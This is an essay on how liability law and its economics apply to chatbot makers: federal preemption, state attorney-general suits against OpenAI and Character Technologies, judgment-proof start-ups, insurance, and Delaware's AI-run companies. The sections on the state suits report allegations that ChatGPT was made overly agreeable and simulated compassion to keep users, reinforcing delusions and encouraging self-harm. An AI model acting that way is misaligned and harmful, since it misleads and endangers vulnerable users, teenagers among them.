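On 20 March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which makes recommendations to Congress but creates no legal obligations (Holland & Knight, 2026). Its main proposal is federal preemption, under which a law passed by Congress would override state law.

Under the White House's national AI policy framework, states could no longer regulate AI development or penalise developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. The administration argues that a patchwork of state rules would damage national competitiveness. It also objects to "open-ended liability" that could cause excessive litigation, DHInsights reports. States would keep their generally applicable laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House’s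 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They would also keep their powers over child protection, fraud and consumer protection, according to Alston & Bird.

If Congress enacted the rule about third parties and courts applied it to damages, the rule would divide the pending suits roughly as follows.

| Suit | Whose conduct did the harm | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raine and the other suicide cases | The user's own, which was not a crime | Survives |
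| Florida State and Tumbler Ridge shootings | A user who committed murder | Could end |
| Adams estate | A user who killed his mother | Could end |
| Jane Doe | A user who allegedly stalked and threatened her | Could end, unless restoring his account counts as OpenAI's own wrong |
| Starbuck | Google's chatbot | Survives |

Ordinary tort law already protects companies from liability for most crimes they could not foresee, so a new federal rule would matter mainly where the company could have foreseen the crime or knew about the danger. It would most help a company whose own safety team had recommended calling the police, which is what the Tumbler Ridge families allege about OpenAI, and that is a poor reason to remove liability. The rule does have some appeal, because a car maker is not liable when someone uses its car in a bank robbery, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses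 than a car.

The rule would also move liability from model builders to deployers. If a debt collector used a licensed model to send illegal threats, the collector would be the third party, and a victim could not hold the model builder responsible under state law even if the builder had known about the threats for months.

The framework's wording might prevent some of these results. To "penalise" a developer could mean only to fine it, which would leave room for damages because their purpose is to compensate. However, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court read a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices as barring an injured patient's negligence and strict liability claims. Negligence law also applies generally, so the framework's exception for generally applicable laws could preserve the claims that the third-party rule would end. Alston & Bird find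 the intended effect on state law unclear.

Another recommendation could threaten the new chatbot laws. States should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. A person may lawfully flatter a teenager, so a company might argue that New York cannot forbid a chatbot from doing the same. New York would have a strong reply in the exception for child protection.

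In September, senators were negotiating a different draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). If only the government could enforce the duty, injured people could not sue under it. The bill's effect on their existing claims would depend on whether "state AI laws" meant only statutes written for AI, such as SB 243, or also the ordinary tort law that Adam Raine's parents rely on.

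### The states' own suits

State attorneys general have sued chatbot companies without waiting for Congress to act. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Pennsylvania has also sued the company. In June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in its own courts.

The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and gave it simulated compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about these risks. OpenAI replied that it has protections many other AI products lack and that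 "no system can be perfect", as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported.

All the suing states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so the suits don't follow the usual party division on regulation. They also involve far fewer attorneys general than the 2023 litigation against Meta, which had 42. Meta has since agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Other states can join the suits against OpenAI later, so the company has reason to take even a small group seriously.

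### Proving deception without proving a death

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans". To prove that ChatGPT hurt a particular child, a lawyer must show what would have happened without it, whereas the state seeks to prove that OpenAI lied by comparing what the company told the public with what it knew.

State consumer protection laws generally forbid statements and omissions that are likely to mislead consumers about something important to them. A company breaks the law when it makes the misleading statement, and a state seeking penalties usually does not have to show that anyone relied on it or suffered harm. Suppose a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers when its own tests had found dangerous advice in one in twenty long conversations. The state could win with the advertisement and the test results, even if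 teenagers who died after using the chatbot had already been suicidal, or if nobody could say whether a better safeguard would have saved them.

A deception claim also avoids much of the dispute over free speech and Section 230. It concerns the company's marketing, which is clearly the company's own information, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. The company can still raise both defences against the allegation that ChatGPT's agreeable manner is itself an unfair practice, because that allegation is about what the chatbot writes.

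The states still have to find statements that are specific enough. Courts tend to treat a general claim to care about safety as promotional talk that no reasonable consumer relies on. A promise that a particular safeguard works is much easier to disprove. OpenAI also publishes accounts of its models' risks, and will say that it disclosed the dangers.

Penalties can be large because states may count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The state did not have to prove that the marketing had injured any individual patient. Because ChatGPT has so many users, the method of counting violations could affect the total penalty more than any other issue.

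Penalties normally go to the state, not to bereaved families, although states can also seek compensation for consumers. A state's case could also help families with their own lawsuits. If a state wins a final judgment that OpenAI misled the public, some courts will stop the company from disputing the same facts in a private suit. A settlement without any admission would not have that effect, but documents made public during the case could still help private plaintiffs.

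The eight states also want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Xinhua reported that some have asked for limits on developing self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. Those limits will be hard to obtain because judges normally fit an injunction to the violation, and misleading parents about a chatbot has little to do with research on self-improvement. Of everything in the suits, this request also conflicts most directly with the White House framework, which would reserve the regulation of AI development for the federal government. The deception claims fit within the framework's exception for consumer protection.

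The states have mostly sued the company that dealt with the public and sometimes the people who ran it. Florida named Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, and Kentucky named Character Technologies' founders but not Google. Press accounts of the eight October suits identify only OpenAI as a defendant and don't mention Microsoft. This is because the claims are about deception, and an investor or chip supplier usually tells consumers nothing about a chatbot's safety, so it hasn't deceived them, however much it knew. A state could still accuse Microsoft of misleading its own customers about Copilot, but that would be a case against Microsoft as a deployer.

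Character Technologies' bankruptcy affects the states less than private plaintiffs. Bankruptcy automatically pauses lawsuits against the company, with an exception for governments enforcing their laws, so Kentucky and Pennsylvania can continue to seek orders against it and have a court set the amount of any penalty. They can collect the money only through the bankruptcy case, where they would compete with the other creditors.

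By early December 2026, no ruling on the merits had been reported in any of these state suits. Because the eight states sued separately, each under a different statute, OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another on almost the same complaint.

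## How the allocation of liability changes spending on safety

Damages compensate people after an injury, and the prospect of paying them can lead a company to prevent the injury. That works only if the liable company has some control over the danger and enough money to pay. Economists worked out most of the theory with cars, factories and boats in mind, and it applies to chatbots with few changes.

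### The price of a safeguard

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. By that test, the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

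Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so their value depends on how much expected harm they remove. Suppose a start-up runs a companion chatbot, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update will seriously harm 100 users, with losses of $10 million each. The total loss would be $1 billion, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. For $3 million a year, the start-up could test every update in long simulated conversations before releasing it. That would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $5 million. The testing costs less than the $5 million of expected harm it prevents, so the start-up is negligent if it doesn't test.

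The economist Steven Shavell showed that negligence and strict liability should both lead a company to buy such a safeguard, as long as it can pay the damages it owes. Under strict liability, the start-up's expected cost falls from $10 million a year to $8 million: $3 million for the safeguard plus $5 million in damages. Under negligence, it falls to $3 million, because a careful company owes no damages and the victims bear the remaining $5 million in harm.

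That difference affects whether the app stays open. If it earns $4 million a year after paying for the safeguard, strict liability turns that profit into a $1 million loss and the start-up closes it. Under negligence, the start-up keeps it running, even though the harm it does exceeds its earnings. Closing it is the better result only if its earnings roughly reflect its value to users.

### A company with too little to lose

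Now suppose the start-up has only $100 million in assets. It cannot lose more than that however many people it harms, so under strict liability the safeguard saves it 0.5% of $100 million, or $500,000 a year. The start-up therefore declines to spend $3 million on the safeguard. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

Negligence works slightly better here. Taking care removes the start-up's liability entirely, so the safeguard saves it 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs. The start-up would need $300 million in assets before the safeguard paid for itself under negligence, and $600 million under strict liability. Negligence therefore has a real advantage for mid-sized companies, but it depends on courts being able to tell who was careful, which is difficult when the alleged carelessness lies in how someone trained a model.

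Shavell (2005) points out that judgment-proof parties also engage in harmful activities too often. Without its safeguard, the start-up expects to pay $1 million a year for harm that costs other people $10 million, so the app is worth running if it earns more than $1 million a year before those payments.

Some judgment-proof companies may instead spend too much on safety, because victims cannot collect money that a company has already spent on care. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (van 't Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) describes this effect when discussing earlier models. The effect is tiny in this example. With a 0.5% chance of disaster, spending $3 million on the safeguard reduces the amount victims can expect to collect by $15,000.

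Owners can also arrange for the company to have little to lose in a lawsuit. *Strategic judgment proofing* (2006) models an entrepreneur who borrows against the company's assets because secured lenders collect before injured people do in a bankruptcy. If the start-up owed such lenders $80 million, only $20 million would remain for its users. Putting victims ahead of the lenders would prevent excessive borrowing, but it has a drawback. The paper also finds that, for a fixed amount of borrowing, secured debt gives the entrepreneur a better reason to take care than junior debt or outside shares do.

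### Adding a defendant who can pay

Suppose the start-up licenses its model from a model builder worth $50 billion. If the two are jointly and severally liable, the builder pays the $900 million that the start-up cannot. Halving the risk would then save the builder $4.5 million a year on average, so it would pay for the safeguard or make it a condition of the licence.

Under several-only liability, a builder found 30% at fault would owe $300 million and would save only $1.5 million by buying the safeguard. Even if the start-up added $500,000, the two would be $1 million short of the cost. The rule on who bears the risk of insolvency can therefore determine whether anyone buys the safeguard.

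An ordinary investor has even less reason to pay. Someone who owns a fifth of the start-up can lose a $20 million stake, so the safeguard is worth $100,000 a year to them. Joint liability of the kind the Adams estate seeks from Microsoft would give a rich investor the same reason to act that the model builder has, but it could also discourage investors from reviewing models.

A user who harms somebody else may be unable to pay for the harm. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) concludes that users who can pay should bear the whole cost. If users have similar, limited assets, the most efficient rule makes the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot. Under that rule, OpenAI would owe the victims of the Florida State shooting the difference between their losses and the gunman's assets, if the law treated ChatGPT as a cause.

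That rule can work badly when the most dangerous customers are also the most eager to buy. If a model builder raises its price to cover losses from fraud, students may cancel before fraudsters do. Hay and Spier also find that the rule distorts product safety when users differ in wealth, and that making only users liable may be better in both situations. But their case for making only users liable assumes that the threat of damages influences users. It is unlikely to influence a man planning a massacre, which strengthens the argument for giving the company a reason to act.

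### Cheaper fixes, indemnities and caps

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued for putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm for the least money. If the model builder could fix the flaw during training for $1 million, instead of the $3 million the start-up would need, making the builder liable would save $2 million. The right defendant depends on the flaw. For a missing age check, it is probably the deployer, which registers the users.

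In theory, the initial choice of who is liable matters less if the companies can bargain. A solvent deployer facing the full $1 billion would pay the builder $1 million to fix the model. But suppose 500 deployers share the risk equally, so that the fix saves each of them $10,000 a year. None would buy it alone, and each might wait for the others to pay. Making the builder liable avoids that problem because all the savings go to the company that can make the fix.

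The table changes one feature of the original example at a time. The safeguard costs $3 million in every row, and strict liability applies.

| Change | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up indemnifies the jointly liable builder | Builder: $4.5 million | The builder still pays, because the promise is worth no more than the start-up's $100 million |
| A solvent bank replaces the start-up and indemnifies the builder | Bank: $5 million; builder: nothing | The bank pays |
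| Users sue only the bank, and a contract caps its claim against the builder at $200,000 | Bank: $5 million; builder: $1,000 | The bank pays, but the builder has almost no reason to fix its model |
| A licence-and-hire deal leaves the start-up with $20 million | Start-up: $100,000 | Nobody pays, unless another company is liable |

The start-up in the last row begins with more money than those in the other rows. Suppose a large firm pays it $2 billion for a licence. While it holds that money, the start-up can pay $1 billion in damages, so it has a strong reason to buy the safeguard. Once it distributes nearly all of the money to shareholders, the safeguard is no longer worth buying, even though the app and its users haven't changed. The engineers who could have built the safeguard may also have left. Shareholders have some reason to leave more money in the company because a court might claw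 back what they take out, but only if they expect a bankruptcy soon enough for such a claim.

### Suppliers who leave

Under joint liability, the model builder in this example would pay $7.5 million a year, with $3 million going to the safeguard and $4.5 million to expected damages. If the licence brings in only $1 million, the builder will stop supplying the start-up.

Something similar happened with medical implants. A company that made jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. Large suppliers then withdrew from the market for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patenting before and after suppliers' legal risk increased. Implant patenting fell sharply, but the suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly. In 1998, Congress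 passed a law that lets most suppliers of implant materials have such suits against them dismissed early.

The study gives a serious reason not to make every supplier liable for a chatbot. DuPont sold an all-purpose material, earned very little from the implants and was poorly placed to test them. A cloud company that rents out chips is in much the same position, but a model builder shapes how the finished chatbot talks and can test for dangerous replies itself. A model builder also usually charges by use, so its income grows with its exposure to liability.

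Suing the manufacturer directly seems to do less damage to innovation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Large groups of suits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was active, the defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the affected category. Competitors in the category also slowed down, but by less. The decline did not spread to other categories and ended soon after the suits did, and the firms kept patenting throughout. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

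The results suggest a delay followed by better products, not a general decline in innovation. But seven years is a long time for patients who needed a new device. A chatbot company has less excuse for waiting, because it can change its model in weeks, while device makers need regulatory approval before selling a new device.

A company may still have a legal reason to delay a safer redesign, because the change can look like an admission that the old product was defective. American courts generally exclude later improvements as proof of negligence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, California's Supreme Court allowed them as evidence in strict liability cases, reasoning that a mass producer would not risk many more injuries just to keep evidence from one plaintiff. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco could therefore try to use its later safeguards to show what it could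 have done earlier.

### Too much caution and too little knowledge

Liability may also lead companies to take excessive precautions. Suppose the start-up's safeguard ends any conversation in which a user sounds distressed. It costs $3 million to run and deprives lonely users of $4 million worth of help. The total cost of $7 million exceeds the $5 million of harm it prevents. But a start-up that must pay for every injury and earns nothing for comforting users will still install the safeguard, because it spends $3 million to avoid paying $5 million.

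Medicine offers some evidence of this. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that direct limits on malpractice liability reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the care had apparently protected doctors more than patients. But an earlier study by Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors who expect to be sued want safer equipment. Limiting deployers' liability could likewise shrink the market for age checks and safety filters.

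Liability may also lead companies to avoid learning about harm. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits were more likely over devices whose injury reports the public could search, so a company has a financial reason to keep such information scarce. The strength of that reason depends on the legal rule. Aiding and abetting claims and SB 243's special duties to minors both depend on what the company knew, so a company can reduce its liability by knowing less. Strict liability offers no such advantage, because the company owes the same damages whether or not it read the conversations. Negligence falls in between, since it also covers what a company should have known. A court worried about discouraging monitoring would do better to make liability depend less on proof that an employee saw a particular message than to refuse liability altogether.

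### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Both companies changed their products soon after prominent lawsuits. The timing fits the theory that liability makes companies more careful, but most of the changes have other plausible causes.

| Company | Suit | Changes that followed | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character Technologies | Megan Garcia, October 2024 | Within a day: plans for stricter models for minors, a clearer notice that characters are not real and an alert after an hour's use | Heavy press coverage of Sewell Setzer's death |
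| Character Technologies | Two Texas families, 9 December 2024 | 12 December: a separate model for teenagers | Criticism from parents and child-safety groups |
| Character Technologies | Several suits pending | 29 October 2025: an end to open-ended chats for under-18s, from 25 November | A federal inquiry, SB 243 and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| OpenAI | The Raines, 26 August 2025 | 29 September 2025: parental controls, with alerts about acute distress | The same federal inquiry and a Senate hearing at which Adam Raine's father testified |

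Character Technologies' early changes were cheap. Removing minors from open-ended chats was more drastic, and it came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Judge Conway let her case proceed, but only one day after senators introduced the bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company said questions from regulators had influenced the decision. It also said fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18, so removing minors probably cost it less than it would have cost an app aimed at children.

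Under the simple theory, a company with so little money would have been less cautious. One explanation is that a business has more to lose than its current assets. Character Technologies needed app stores, investors and eventually a buyer, and any of them might have refused to deal with a company that seemed dangerous to children. Google, a co-defendant, may also have pressed for changes, although there is no public evidence that it did.

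OpenAI's case is also hard to interpret. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. But it was already working on some of these problems before the suit. It had withdrawn an overly flattering update in April 2025 and added reminders to take breaks in early August. It released the parental controls about a month after the suit, which suggests that the publicity at least sped them up. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits, from ChatGPT. By then it had newer models that most users preferred, so the lawsuits may have had little influence on that decision.

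These changes show that safeguards were feasible and that companies adopted them quickly under pressure, but not how much of that pressure came from expected damages and how much from bad publicity. A better test would compare similar companies that faced different legal risks, as Galasso and Luo did with medical devices, but nobody has yet published one for chatbots.

### Punitive damages for near misses

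The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in the magazine Noema that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it could get. To address risks too large for any company to pay for, he proposed adding punitive damages to smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

Suppose the flaw behind the start-up's potential disaster also has a 50% chance each year of causing a single $2 million injury. The $900 million that the start-up could not pay after a disaster is an expected loss of $9 million a year. If a court would add $18 million in punitive damages to the award for the smaller injury, the start-up's expected payments would rise by the same $9 million a year. A safeguard that halved both risks would then save it $5.5 million a year: $500,000 in damages for the disaster, $500,000 in ordinary damages for the smaller injury and $4.5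 million in punitive damages. The start-up would buy the safeguard, and it could afford the $20 million award if the smaller injury still occurred.

A company could game punitive damages by preventing small injuries without making a disaster any less likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and answers that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. That is sensible, but the correlation is very hard to measure, especially for a disaster that has never happened. He also concedes, in a post for the research institute LawAI, that his method works poorly for dangers that come without warning. It is also hard to hold a company liable when its progress pushes its rivals to take more risks.

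Another obstacle is that American law normally allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the $18 million award is exactly nine times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it forbade juries to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. An award based on 100 people who might have been injured could be challenged on the same ground, and a legislature could not remove a constitutional limit.

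Other researchers would give lawsuits a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI directly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on others without paying for them. His argument is good for a company that can pay. For the start-up with $100 million, direct regulation has a clear advantage, because a regulator can require the $3 million safeguard before anyone gets hurt.

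### Making companies buy insurance

Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If the start-up had to insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it, so spending $3 million on the safeguard would save it $5 million in premiums.

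This works only if the insurer can check that the start-up is testing its updates. If every company pays the same premium, testing saves the start-up no money. The start-up would be less careful than without insurance, because its $100 million would no longer be at stake. Deductibles help because the company still pays part of each loss.

Insurers have sometimes been effective private regulators. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes often become law (CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). But insurers have also underpriced policies to win customers and rewarded paperwork instead of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews both kinds of case and recommends requiring a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through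 a mutual insurer that they own together, which would give each a reason to watch the others. Trout would not let a company satisfy the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, since the company would still bear its own risk.

Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), so he has an interest in whether insurance improves safety. But he expects it to help much less with ordinary accidents to a product's own users, the kind of harm most chatbot suits involve, because customers and courts already put pressure on the company. He may be overestimating that pressure for companion chatbots, whose users include teenagers who can't judge the risks.

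*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes spreading a bankrupt company's remaining liability across the rest of the industry. In the example, other AI companies would pay the $900 million. Victims would get their money, but careful companies would pay for a careless one, and any single competitor might gain too little from preventing the disaster to police the start-up.

### What insurers offer in 2026

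Without a legal requirement, some insurers are excluding AI risks while others are covering them. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the data company Verisk, to their general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialist firms are selling cover for AI failures. AIUC offers up to $50 million, tied to an audit of the customer's system. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January, and a Munich Re subsidiary introduced a policy for small businesses in March.

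Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI-related threats. Of the cases where the public materials addressed a threat, 53% were described as covered, 20% were described as excluded and the rest were unclear. These figures probably overstate the real protection, because the researchers relied heavily on marketing materials rather than the contracts that would decide a claim.

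The available policies are also small compared with the start-up's risk. A $50 million policy would raise the amount victims could collect from $100 million to $150 million. Even if the premium fully reflected the safeguard, the start-up would save only $750,000 a year in total, up from $500,000. The audit might do more good than the money if the insurer refused to cover a company that failed it.

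Insurers' largest worry is that many deployers rent the same few models. One bad update could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, while insurance normally depends on most customers having no accident in a given year. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this accumulated risk.

### What Anthropic tells investors

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its warnings about risk fill 90 pages (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). Among them are that losses from a disaster could exceed what insurers can cover or know how to assess, and that extra safety testing could hurt the company's competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns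 Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Microsoft has also warned in its annual reports that failures of its AI systems could lead to legal liability.

Such warnings are weak evidence that liability changes spending. Companies list every risk they can think of because shareholders may sue over one they left out. The warning about competition is more informative, because competition gives companies a reason to underspend on safety that damages alone may not outweigh.

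In mid-2025 Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt most of the AI start-ups he examined, with Anthropic a possible exception. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand. It could pay the $1 billion in the example many times over, so the threat of damages should affect it fully for all but the very largest disasters. For injuries to individual users, the judgment-proof problem now lies mainly with smaller deployers such as Character Technologies, which is a reason to keep solvent model builders liable for flaws they can fix.

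### Delaware's companies run by AI agents

A plan in Delaware would create companies in which an AI agent, not a person, manages the daily business. John Nay, who runs the AI compliance software company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, announced it on 13 July 2026 in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Each "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, would have a single owner, who would normally not be liable for the AIC's debts. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* criticises the plan for granting that protection to systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and notes that Norm Ai helped design the framework.

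In a draft dated 2 June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would require an AIC to hold capital but not insurance. The AIC would have to hold at least a minimum amount, set by the Secretary of State, in cash or similar assets, and its total assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than that amount. It could not pay money to its owner if the payment would leave it short of these requirements, which would help prevent the kind of payout that follows some licence-and-hire deals. The only insurance mentioned in the draft is cover that an AIC "may" buy for liability connected with being its owner.

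The effect on safety would depend on the minimum, which the draft leaves blank. An AIC with $5 million would save $25,000 a year by buying the $3 million safeguard. A $600 million minimum would make the safeguard worthwhile under strict liability, but would exclude almost every start-up, including ones whose products would do far more good than harm.

The draft bill may expose owners to more liability than intended. It requires an owner to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. A $1 billion judgment would leave almost any AIC short of capital, so a victim could argue that the owner must cover the shortfall. The owner would answer that, under another section, an AIC's debts are solely its own. If the victim were right, the liability shield would give owners almost no protection. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter,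 told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that the shield is the incentive for companies to join the programme, so legislators will probably have to clarify the point.

The programme would not cover a companion chatbot for teenagers in any case. During the test period an AIC could do business only with other organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals. Legislators are not expected to consider the bill until 2027.
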